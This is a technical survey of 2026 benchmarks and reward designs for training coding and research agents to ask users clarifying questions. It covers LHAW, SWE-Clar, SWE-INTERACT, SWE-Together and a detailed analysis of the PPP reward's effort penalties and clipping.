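A summary drops many details at once, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes one or two phrases at a time from tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, MCP-Atlas and TheAgentCompany. Gulati and colleagues later used a subset of these tasks in their timing experiments.

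Google's Gemini 3 Flash first splits the instructions into pieces and labels each as a goal, an input, a constraint or context. A constraint is a rule or limit, such as a budget for a flight, and context is background knowledge, such as which people "the team" refers to. The model scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality, meaning how much harm a wrong value would do, and for guessability, meaning how easily the agent could recover it. The priority for removal is

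priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong name fails the task and the agent cannot find the right one. An equally important input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find it by listing a folder's contents.

The model can delete a phrase or replace it with something vaguer. In one task, the user wants spreadsheet headers in a particular sky blue and the values horizontally centered. Deletion leaves an instruction to make sure all values "are in their cells", which is odd enough to show that something is missing. A vaguer version asks for "a specific shade of blue" and reads naturally. In a test on TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash completed 30% of tasks with deletions and 19% of those with vague replacements at least once in three attempts. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording leads agents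 to make confident assumptions. The released tasks all use deletion, so they may be easier to recognize as incomplete than real requests.

The next step tests whether the removal matters by having agents attempt the shortened task several times without help. Pu and colleagues sort the results into four classes:

| Class | What happens without the detail |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt fails |
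| Divergent | At least one attempt succeeds, but the results vary |
| Benign | Every attempt succeeds with the same result |
| New task | Every attempt reaches the same different result, which fits the shortened instructions |

They discard the new tasks. For example, removing the age range from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request to find all users, which is a complete task that an agent has no reason to question. Of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks. The final collection has 285 tasks, 100 of them based on SWE-Bench Pro.

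### LHAW's ask tool and results

The agent's prompt warns that the task may lack critical information and tells it to use a tool named ask_user. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 plays the user and answers the agent's questions. It has the complete instructions, the shortened ones and a list of the removed phrases. Its prompt tells it to find what is missing, give the exact value and answer only what the agent asked.

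The table gives the share of shortened tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, first without the tool and then with it. The ask rate is in brackets.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42% → 74% (97%) | 34% → 40% (87%) | 69% → 91% (81%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% → 78% (73%) | 32% → 39% (48%) | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% → 71% (73%) | 29% → 35% (79%) | 79% → 79% (11%) |
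| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 72% (63%) | 32% → 37% (18%) | 69% → 73% (12%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% → 65% (50%) | 32% → 36% (32%) | 73% → 72% (0%) |

On MCP-Atlas, every model gained at least 21 points. The gains came mostly from outcome-critical tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70% and GPT-5.2 from 14% to 76%. On code repair, only GPT-5.2 asked often and only GPT-5.2 gained much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas but only 11% on SWE-Bench Pro, although both prompts warned of missing information. One possible reason is that a codebase gives an agent more to explore. Another is that developers train models heavily on fully specified coding tasks, where asking brings no benefit.

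Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, yet when the tool was available its score rose from 82% to 91% on divergent tasks and fell from 94% to 86% on benign ones. These changes give a rough idea of how much the scores vary by chance. Each class has only 31 to 35 tasks, so a change of that size in one class is weak evidence that a model's questions helped.

GPT-5.2's gain on the 31 outcome-critical coding tasks was much larger, from 0% to 71%, close to the 72% it achieved with the complete instructions. But the 0% baseline probably exaggerates the effect. Without the tool, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical tasks and all of the others, exactly as the definitions require, so its own attempts appear to have been used to classify the tasks. Some of its failures would have been bad luck, and it might have solved a few of these tasks on a second try without asking. The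 other three models solved 26–45% of the outcome-critical tasks without asking, so whether a detail is critical depends on the model. Researchers who want to train an agent on such tasks should check which removals make that agent fail, and check again as it improves.

Success also depends on the kind of detail that is missing. Without the tool, GPT-5.2 solved 61% of coding tasks that lacked a goal, 66% of those that lacked a constraint, 78% of those that lacked an input and 83% of those that lacked context. Asking about a missing constraint can help even late in a repair. When Gulati and colleagues supplied the constraint themselves, success on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 56% to 81% if the agent received it a tenth of the way through the run, and to 68% if it came near the end.

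Pu and colleagues also tested whether describing the user differently would change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions. In 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, it asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when the user was a busy executive. Its average score for completed parts of the task rose by 25.6 points with access to the waiting user and by 16.7 with access to the executive, so the 142 additional questions added about 9 points. The model asked the busy user fewer questions without any training for this purpose.

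A language model also reviewed the questions for faults, and the most common fault was putting several questions into a single message. The reviewer found some fault in question quality in 97% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. Whether combining questions is a fault depends on the user, who may prefer one interruption to three, but it can cause errors. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, describes agents that asked several things at once and then matched the answers to the wrong questions.

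### How much the author gives away

The rules for the simulated author determine which questions training will reinforce. If the author of the Astropy issue answered every question with all the details it had, "Can you tell me more?" would lead to the same successful repair as "Which method fails?", and GRPO would make both more likely. If the author gives only what the agent asks for, the vague question leads to failed repairs more often, and the precise one gets the higher advantage. *Ambig-SWE* uses this stricter rule. LHAW's standard prompt also limits the user to what the agent asked, but it first tells the user to look for the missing details, which could lead the simulated user to reveal them in reply to a broad question.

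A simulated user who volunteers details can also be realistic, since many people explain what they want in stages. The simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) reveals requirements gradually and criticizes the agent's work as it goes. An agent trained with such a user can get many of the details by showing unfinished work and waiting, so it has less reason to learn to ask.

The simulated author also needs a rule for questions it can't answer. If it invents an answer, the agent may follow it, fail the hidden tests and receive a negative advantage for having asked. A reply of "I don't have that information" uses up a turn but doesn't mislead the agent. Over many rollouts, the agent can learn from such replies to ask about behavior the author has seen rather than code the author hasn't. For MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues used a stricter prompt that forbids the simulated user to guess or use common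 sense and tells it to say it isn't sure or can't remember. For other questions, their general policy is to tell the agent to use its best judgment, which means going ahead with an assumption.

All these simulated authors have less information than a real one. A real author can often check a detail missing from the issue or decide it on the spot. The simulated author has only the text, so an agent may learn to avoid questions that a real person could easily have answered.

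Simulated users seem to make few errors. *AppWorld-UL* found 4 wrong answers among 312, and changing the model that played the user had little effect on the agent's score. *ClarEval* (2026) uses fixed rules to decide whether a question asks about the missing detail. The rules agreed with a language-model judge on 193 of 200 questions, but rejected 5 of the 89 that the judge accepted. In training, each such rejection means that the agent asks a good question and doesn't get the answer.

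### Tasks on which the agent should stay silent

If every training task is missing details, an agent can do well by always asking, without reading the instructions closely. Suppose an agent solves 30% of vague issues by guessing and 80% after asking, and solves 80% of complete issues either way. It gets a reward of 1 for solving an issue and loses 0.1 for each question. On vague issues, asking averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and guessing averages 0.3, so the agent learns to ask. On complete issues, asking averages 0.7 and not asking averages 0.8.

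If half the issues are complete, the average rewards are as follows:

| Behavior | Reward with a cost of 0.1 per question | Reward with no cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Always asks | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Asks only on vague issues | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Complete tasks reward restraint only if questions carry a penalty. Without one, always asking scores as well as asking only when necessary. Even with the penalty, the difference is just 0.05, much less than the gain from learning to ask at all, so an agent could first learn to ask on every task and become selective only much later in training.

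The complete tasks should also resemble the vague ones. In *Ambig-SWE*, the agent could tell them apart by length, since the vague tasks are summaries with far fewer words. LHAW's benign tasks are better because, like its outcome-critical tasks, they lack a phrase, but one the agent can infer. The agent therefore has to judge whether the gap matters.

Tests need the same mixture of vague and complete instructions. An agent trained with *CLEAT* (2026), a method for teaching agents to clarify instructions, asked on 85.6% of vague instructions and reached 84% accuracy across vague and complete ones. Some methods with similar ask rates on vague instructions were much less accurate. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) varies how much of the specification is missing and how many questions the agent may ask during training. If three details are missing and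 the agent may ask only one question, for example, it has to ask about the detail that matters most.

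## Coding agents and simulated clients in longer projects

People who commission software usually start with a rough description of what they want, not a complete specification with one detail missing. They then answer the developer's questions and object when the result is wrong. Several benchmarks from 2026 simulate this process over whole projects or long coding sessions. They test existing models without training any, so they show what agents still need to learn but not how to teach it. They can also distinguish an agent that never learned of a requirement from one that learned of it and then wrote faulty code. *Ambig-SWE*, which uses rewritten bug reports, mostly can't make this distinction because it scores only the final repair and the amount of new information in the answers.

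### Freelance jobs with the questions first

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request for new software and a folder of working files. It can ask a simulated client any number of questions before it starts writing code, but none afterwards.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client and has the complete requirements. A supervisor agent checks each of the client's replies for errors, omissions and details the coding agent didn't ask for. It sent back 561 of 4,418 replies. At least 300 first drafts, about 7% of the total, contained an error, and revision corrected 258 of them. This error rate is well above that in *AppWorld-UL*, perhaps because the requirements of a whole project are harder to summarize than a single missing fact.

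After the agent finishes asking questions, the researchers copy the conversation into two separate runs. In one, the agent writes the software, and the task counts as complete only if the software passes every test. In the other, the agent answers written questions about the requirements, 512 in all. A correct answer scores 1, an incomplete one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Keeping the runs separate prevents the written questions from giving the agent hints while it codes.

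The original request leaves out some requirements, and Li and colleagues also count how many of these the client disclosed. A requirement counts only if the client's replies stated every important part of it.

| Model | Tasks completed | Score on requirement questions | Hidden requirements fully disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 249 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 261 |
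| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 212 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 220 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 202 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 198 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 201 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 172 |

Models that obtained more requirements from the client generally completed more tasks, although stronger models may be better at both. The completion rates are uncertain by about nine or ten points in either direction, so models next to each other in the table may be equally good.

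### Questions not asked and questions asked badly

Two of the models also attempted the tasks under other conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks they completed.

| Model | No client | Questions before coding | Questions during coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Both models did far better when they could question a client. Part of this gain probably comes from learning basic facts that an agent may be unable to guess, such as how the tests start the program and what output they expect.

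GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 tasks after questioning the client and 25 when it had the complete requirements. Roughly half of the 51 failures therefore seem to come from missing or misunderstood information, and the other half from the difficulty of the programming. The split is similar for GLM-5.3 Flash, with 61 and 29 failures.

The agents stopped asking questions early, even though the prompt told them to ask about critical details and set no limit on questions. When they stopped, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents also had partial answers and the working files, so they knew more than these percentages show. GPT-6 Astra gave fully correct answers to 404 of the 512 requirement questions.

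*SWE-Clar* doesn't report how many questions were wasted, but *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to it. Its 480 tasks require an agent to build a program from a short, vague description, and the agent can ask up to 16 questions. The simulated user matches each question against a list of hidden requirements and gives a stock reply if none fits. Depending on the model, 20% to 29% of questions got the stock reply. Some of these questions may have been too vague, and others may have been about details the project never specified.

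GPT-5.5 uncovered 73.7% of the hidden requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 uncovered 69.6%, but Opus passed slightly more of the test cases (38.2% versus 37.2%). Peng and colleagues then added all the hidden answers to the description before the agent started, so that it didn't need to ask. Four of the six models still did worse than when they were given a single coherent specification. So the agent has to combine the answers into a consistent design as well as collect them.

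This may help explain why asking questions during coding worked poorly in *SWE-Clar*. Agents that could keep asking while they coded had a task completion rate 23 to 26 percentage points lower than agents that asked everything first, and they also scored lower on the requirement questions. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused earlier assumptions with later answers. The agents may also have put off important questions once they had started coding, even though they could ask at any time.

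However, a real client may not have all the answers at the start. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements that emerged after the start came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The simulated client can disclose all of them at once, including any that the real client hadn't yet thought of, so the simulation favors asking early.

### Answered but not used

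Agents usually understood what the client told them. After the client had fully disclosed a requirement, agents answered the question about it wrongly in 3% to 6% of cases and incompletely in another 2% to 15%.

Failures in the code were more common. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error for malformed historical data but return an empty result for a valid, empty history. But its code converted the data to a list before checking it. This turned a malformed input into a valid empty list, so the program reported no error.

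GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, wrote code that failed the tests for about 11% of the 512 requirements. In a separate run, it had correctly explained about two thirds of those failed requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash had correctly explained about one third of the requirements that their own code failed. More of Astra's failures therefore came from the coding than from the conversation, so a reward based only on the outcome would penalize many of its good questions.

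### A developer who reveals the goal in stages

*SWE-INTERACT* has 75 tasks, 25 each from the coding benchmarks SWE-Bench Pro, SWE Atlas and DeepSWE, and a simulated user who reveals requirements gradually. The researchers based this user on a common type in SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. The "Expert Nitpicker", as they call it, is a senior developer who writes short, casual messages and cares about exact details.

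The simulated developer has the full instructions but begins with a vague request. It approves any reasonable plan and waits for the agent to write code. Unlike the simulated issue author in *Ambig-SWE*, it can then search the agent's files and read the agent's changes. It raises one problem at a time and states the exact requirement, until it is satisfied. The agent communicates with the developer through an ask_user tool, and the original benchmark's tests or grading criteria score the final code.

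| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved with the simulated developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The success rates of the two best models fell by about half. Failure to learn what the developer wanted was not the main reason. A language model compared each version of the code with a list of goals, and by the end GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90% of the goals on average. Kimi K2.6 addressed far fewer because it usually submitted its work after the first correction and never received the rest.

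GPT-5.5 labeled the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful runs, with more than one label allowed per run. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each accounted for about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up 14%, and necessary requirements that the developer never mentioned made up another 12%. In one such case, the tests called a function with a single argument and expected a default for the other, but the developer had never mentioned the default.

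Agents get little credit for good questions in this test. The simulated developer is prompted to avoid long clarification interviews, hold back most details until it reviews the code, and answer only one part of a message that combines several unrelated questions. An agent that asks early about a required function name may get no useful answer and later receive a complaint about the name.

The developer's reluctance explains only a small part of the lower scores. With a more forthcoming simulated user, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks, still far below their results with full instructions.

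*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that giving requirements in stages can improve results. The study tested 12 models on 61 tasks, using the same final tests each time. The models completed 40.3% of tasks when they had all the requirements at the start, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when the simulated user also reported failures.

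In this study, a program supplied each new group of requirements whether or not the agent asked. The agent could also work on the code again at each stage, so some of the gain may come from the extra work. In *SWE-INTERACT*, by contrast, the agent had to keep the conversation going and piece together the specification from brief complaints. A gradual conversation therefore doesn't have to hurt performance, provided the agent gets clear information and enough time to use it.

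The two studies also disagree about forgotten requirements. Feng and colleagues gave each of 263 failures one main cause, and they attributed only 13 to the agent omitting something the user had stated. Incorrect behavior and broken builds were each more than five times as common. Feng and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, which may forget less, but they also labeled failures differently, so it isn't clear how much models have improved.

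### Replaying real users

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from 11,260 recorded sessions between people and coding agents and keeps 109 in which the researchers could restore the original code and check the result. A language model replays the user's side of each session with a new agent. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, tell the agent to check something external, or stay silent, in which case the agent receives a neutral message to continue.

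To measure how faithful the simulator is, Wu and colleagues divide the real user's messages into separate requests and compare them with the simulated ones:

Intent Coverage = 0.70 × recall + 0.30 × precision

Recall measures how fully the simulator conveys the original requests, and precision measures how closely its messages keep to what the real user wanted. With a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.70, coverage is 0.72. Coverage ranged from 0.68 to 0.72 across the seven models tested, so the simulator treated them similarly. But recall was between 0.71 and 0.74, so the simulator left out more than a quarter of the original requests, although the agent may sometimes have done the work without being told.

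A second measure, User Correction, adds 1 for each explicit correction and 0.2 for each hint that something may be wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of its attempts and averaged a score of 1.38, while MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% and averaged 2.17. Across the seven models, the correlation between success and User Correction was −0.92. New requests and background information don't count as corrections, so an agent can lower its score by asking before it makes a mistake. However, the measure doesn't penalize an agent for asking too often.

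Four people compared real sessions with simulated ones and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a simulator can sound human without doing what a particular user would have done. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested this by replaying 89 recorded sessions with several simulators and having a language model label the simulators' errors.

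In 96% of replays, the *SWE-Together* simulator let the agent continue at a point where the real user had stepped in. The *SWE-INTERACT* simulator requested something earlier than the real user had in 53% of replays, and requested work the real user never wanted in 70%. Kim and colleagues ran both simulators on GPT-5.6 Luna and gave the *SWE-INTERACT* simulator requirements extracted by their own system, so the original versions may behave somewhat differently. Their own simulator made most of these errors less often, but it still requested unwanted work in 52% of replays.

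In training, these errors could teach the agent to ask less than a real user would want. If a simulated user mentions requirements too early, the agent gains nothing by asking for them. If the simulated user responds to a question by telling the agent to continue, the agent uses a turn and learns nothing.

The opening request can also change which model appears best. In replays of 58 tasks with Kim and colleagues' simulator, GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked third when users began with a detailed request, but the two swapped places when the request was brief. Each model attempted each task only once, and the two groups had just 26 and 32 tasks, so these rankings are uncertain.

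## Rewarding task success and charging for the user's effort

Sun and colleagues trained an agent with a reward that covers both the task result and the burden on the user. Their method, PPP, aims to make the agent productive, proactive and personalized. Its training environment, UserVille, supplies vague tasks, simulated users who answer questions, and a rating of each question. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and a later revision added a study with human participants.

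### Vague tasks and particular users

UserVille covers two kinds of work. In code search, the agent reads a software project and lists the functions that a bug fix would have to change. It can't edit the code, so a rollout takes less compute than a full repair. In web research, the agent answers hard factual questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed collection of documents.

The vague version of each task keeps at most one key detail. Bug reports shrink from an average of 194 words to 11, and research questions from 97 words to 18. One research question describes a child who went missing several times between 2014 and 2018, and asks what color shirt the child was last wearing in 2018. The vague version asks about the shirt without describing the child, so the agent can't tell which child to search for.

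Each simulated user has the precise version of the task and one of 20 profiles, most of which include a preference about questions. Training uses 12 of the profiles. In these, for example, one user wants each question to be a single short sentence, another answers only multiple-choice questions, and a third wants no questions. The other eight profiles are for testing and mostly concern format, such as asking questions in Italian or including a joke.

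### Three levels of effort

The simulated user answers each question and then classifies the effort the answer took:

- Low effort means the answer is in the precise version of the task.
- Medium effort means the user can't or won't answer, and replies with something like "I don't know."
- High effort means the user gives an answer that goes beyond the precise version, as if after reading documentation or searching the code.

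In one test, a user reported a confusing error when removing a column from a table of time-series data. The agent repeatedly failed to reproduce the error, then asked which sequence of operations had caused it. The user described the steps, and the agent fixed the bug. The question counted as low effort because the original bug report contained the steps.

A real author might immediately know something the report left out, but UserVille would still count a question about it as medium or high effort.

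### The price of a question

The reward for a rollout is the sum of three scores:

R = task score + question score + preference score

The task score measures whether the agent got the right result. The question score is +0.05 if all the agent's questions are low effort. Otherwise, it is a penalty of 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. The preference score is +0.05 if the agent fully respects the user's preference, and otherwise a penalty that depends on the preference.

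In the earlier invoice example, the agent has a 70% chance of guessing the right time zone, so guessing is worth 0.7 on average if we leave preferences aside. If the time zone is in the full bug report, asking is worth 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. If the maintainers have to look through customer contracts for it, asking is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the agent should guess.

Usually the agent doesn't know how much effort a question will take. If the probabilities of low, medium and high effort are e, m and h, the expected question score is

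0.05e − 0.1m − 0.5h

A question with a 60% chance of taking low effort, 30% of medium and 10% of high has an expected score of 0.03 − 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.05, so it is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. A question certain to take high effort has to raise it by more than 50 points. A question certain to take medium effort has to raise it by more than 10 points, but "I don't know" rarely helps an agent succeed.

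A question that is certain to take the user little effort earns a positive question score even if the answer is useless. If the only other possibility is that the user can't answer, the expected score is positive when the chance of low effort is above two thirds. If the other possibility is that the user has to do some work, that chance has to be above 91%.

The penalty for violating a user's preferences can be much larger. The agent loses 1 if it asks anything of a user who wants no questions. If it asks that user an easy question and succeeds, it gets 1 + 0.05 − 1 = 0.05. It gets the same 0.05 if it stays silent and fails, because it respected the preference. So even a question that turned certain failure into certain success would not increase the agent's reward. If a user wants at least three rounds of questions, the agent loses 1 for each missing round.

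### How clipping changes the price

These sums assume that training uses the rewards unchanged, but the paper's formula for the advantage first limits them to between 0 and 1:

Aᵢ = (clip(Rᵢ, 0, 1) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are again the group's mean and standard deviation. The clip function turns any negative reward into 0 and any reward above 1 into 1. The table shows its effect for a user with no preference, assuming that a run without questions earns no bonus. (The paper doesn't settle this point, though its appendix describes the bonus as a way to encourage necessary questions.)

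| Run | Reward | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds after a low-effort question | 1.05 | 1 |
| Succeeds without asking | 1 | 1 |
| Succeeds after a medium-effort question | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Succeeds after a high-effort question | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fails after a low-effort question | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fails without asking | 0 | 0 |
| Fails after a medium-effort question | −0.1 | 0 |
| Fails after a high-effort question | −0.5 | 0 |

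Clipping removes the penalties when the agent fails, so a bad question lowers the reward only if the agent goes on to succeed. On hard tasks, the expected penalty for a bad question is therefore small. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of success without asking. Without clipping, a high-effort question would have to raise that chance by 50 points, to 70%, to be worth asking. With clipping, the expected reward after asking is half the new chance of success, so the question is worth asking once that chance is above 40%, a rise of 20 points.

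The bonus, by contrast, applies to failed runs but not to perfect ones. This removes an incentive to ask an easy but needless question on a task the agent can already do. The bonus can also help an agent start asking. If all eight rollouts of a task fail and only one includes an easy question, that rollout gets a reward of 0.05 and the rest get 0. Its advantage is about +2.65, so training reinforces the question despite the failure.

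Taken literally, the formula can also reinforce failures and penalize successes, because it clips each reward but calculates μ and σ from the unclipped rewards. Suppose all eight rollouts fail, and one of them includes a high-effort question. The mean is −0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.165. Every clipped reward is 0, so every rollout gets an advantage of (0 + 0.0625)/0.165 = +0.38, and training reinforces all eight failures, including the one with the high-effort question. If instead all eight succeed, seven after an easy question and one without asking, every rollout gets an advantage of −2.65.

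Training on such advantages would probably have damaged the model, so the code most likely clips the rewards before averaging them. In that case both groups have advantages of zero. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a month earlier with the same first author, gives nearly the same formula for a different problem. There, μ and σ are computed from outcome rewards of 0 or 1, and the penalties appear only inside the clip, so a penalty can't shift the average. The PPP formula may be an adaptation that doesn't account for this difference.

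Even without clipping, GRPO can give a small penalty the same effect as a large one. If seven rollouts score 1 and the eighth scores 0.9 because it asked a medium-effort question, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. A high-effort question that lowered its reward to 0.5 would give the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale. The two penalties have different effects only when the group's rewards also vary for other reasons.

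*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with adding several rewards before applying GRPO. It instead normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. This improved training on tool calling, mathematics and coding, but the paper doesn't test it on questions to users. In PPP, it would let the penalties count on failed runs too, unless they were clipped.

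### Testing the penalties and the bonus

An appendix to the PPP paper reports a preliminary test of the question score. A "good" question there appears to mean a low-effort one.

| Question score | Questions | Good questions | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties cut bad questions from 2.26 to 0.08, so clipping didn't cancel the penalties. But they also removed 70% of the good questions. The bonus brought some of these back without adding bad ones. If the code clips rewards as the paper describes, the bonus must have worked mainly through runs that failed or had lost points for some other reason.

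The test only turns the penalties and the bonus on or off. It doesn't compare different sizes, such as penalties of 0.5 and 0.3, and its results don't include task success. So it supports having both parts of the question score but gives little evidence for their sizes, even though Sun and colleagues present it as a justification of their coefficients.

### Training and results

The base model was Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, which ByteDance Seed's *Seed OSS 36B Base woSyn* (2025) lists as an August 2025 release. Each training task appeared 12 times in vague form, each time with a different user profile, and once in precise form. Training ran for 200 steps. The tests used 488 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Verified and 100 research questions.

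For code search, task accuracy is the F1 score, which combines the share of listed functions that are correct with the share of correct functions that the agent listed. For web research, it is the percentage of correct answers. The other two measures are the percentage of sessions that were low effort and the percentage that respected the user's preference. The table gives the results on vague tasks, averaged over all 20 profiles.

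| Model or reward | Code: accuracy | Code: low effort | Code: preference | Web: accuracy | Web: low effort | Web: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 43.2 | 71.4 |
| Base model | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| Full PPP reward | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |
| No question score | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 77.2 |
| No preference score | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 47.4 | 55.5 |
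| Task score only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |

On code search, adding the question and preference scores nearly doubled the share of low-effort sessions but didn't make the agent better at the task. Sun and colleagues argue that an agent with no incentive to ask well sends the user poor questions instead of resolving what is blocking it, which can hurt its performance. Removing only the question score lowered accuracy to 53.4, but that agent still had the preference score, which pushes it to ask some users at least three times. The agent trained on task success alone wasn't pushed to ask, and it did at least as well as PPP.

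The two user-related scores also conflict with each other. Without the preference score, 87.2% of code-search sessions were low effort. One likely reason for the conflict is that some simulated users reply "I don't know" to any question that isn't in their preferred form, and an agent trying to satisfy a user who wants several questions has more chances to ask a bad one. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* proposes a regularizer that discourages redundant questions, as another way to balance gathering information against asking too much of the user.

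On web research, the improvement in effort was much smaller, from 37.6% to 47.7%. Clipping may be part of the reason, because the agent fails most of these tasks and the penalties have no effect on failed runs.

The effort measure counts a session as high effort if the agent gives a wrong answer to a vague task without asking anything, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake. But it counts the session as low effort if the agent asks one easy question and then gives the same wrong answer. Some of PPP's improvement could therefore come from asking at all rather than from asking better questions.

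The result also depends on which model simulates the user. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-5-Nano, the simulator used in training, the share of low-effort sessions on code search rose from 75.6% to 89.5%, although the agent was the same. Task accuracy varied less, between 54.7 and 58.1 across five simulators. The paper takes the small variation as evidence of robustness, which is reasonable for accuracy but less so for effort. Stronger simulators may find more answers in the precise task, or they may classify questions more leniently.

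Averaged over the six columns above, PPP scores 62.0, the base model 45.3 and GPT-5 40.4. PPP therefore leads GPT-5 by 21.6 points, the figure Sun and colleagues gave in the abstract of their first version. The revised paper says that PPP beats strong models including GPT-5 by an average of 16.7 points, but that is its gain over the base model. Well over half of the lead over GPT-5 comes from one column, preferences in code search. On code-search accuracy, PPP leads GPT-5 by only 0.4 points.

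The introduction also credits interaction with raising code-search accuracy from 44.1 to 64.5. But according to the results section, agents that couldn't ask questions got both scores, 44.1 on vague tasks and 64.5 on precise ones. PPP scored 56.3 on vague tasks, which suggests that asking questions recovered only part of the missing information.

### When the trained agent asks

Before training, the model asked at least one question on about half of the vague tasks. After training, it did so on 100% of the vague code search tasks and 85% of the vague web research tasks, while its ask rate on precise tasks stayed low. This is the pattern a developer would want, but the test is easy because, as in *Ambig-SWE*, the agent could tell vague tasks from precise ones by length alone. The paper also doesn't break the ask rate down by user preference. If any of the code search users wanted no questions,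 a rate of 100% means the agent asked them anyway.

The average number of questions per code-search session rose from about 0.5 to 1.2 during training. Low-effort questions increased throughout, high-effort ones stayed rare, and medium-effort ones rose and then fell. The agent seems to have learned first to ask more and then to avoid questions the user couldn't answer. Without the question score, medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing.

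The agent improved on all eight preferences it hadn't seen in training, while the agent trained without a preference score got worse after about 100 steps. At first, that second agent followed a request for questions in JSON format almost every time, but by the end it did so only about 30% of the time. These preferences mostly concern format, so the result provides little evidence about whether the agent can adapt the timing of its questions to a new user.

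Sun and colleagues also tested the code-search agent on complete repairs, in which it had to edit the code and pass the project's tests. On vague versions of 100 tasks, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% during training, and its questions rose from 0.1 to 1.8 per task. On the precise versions, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53.0%. With only 100 tasks, chance could explain the fall, and perhaps the rise. If both changes are real, training improved the agent's performance on vague tasks more than it reduced it on precise ones.

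### People's ratings of the agent

In the user study, 33 people with programming experience worked with the PPP agent, its base model and GPT-5, without knowing which was which. Each agent attempted the same 100 coding tasks, for a total of 300 sessions. Each session began with a short message about the bug. The participant then answered the agent's questions or made further requests, and rated the agent at the end.

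| | PPP | Base model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.75 | 3.45 | 3.79 |
| Problems resolved | 71% | 70% | 85% |

The comparison with the base model is more informative because the two agents resolved almost the same share of problems. The 0.30 difference in ratings therefore probably reflects how they dealt with the user. PPP also came close to GPT-5's rating while resolving far fewer problems. However, each participant rated about nine sessions on average, so the ratings aren't independent, and a few people with strong opinions could have affected the results.

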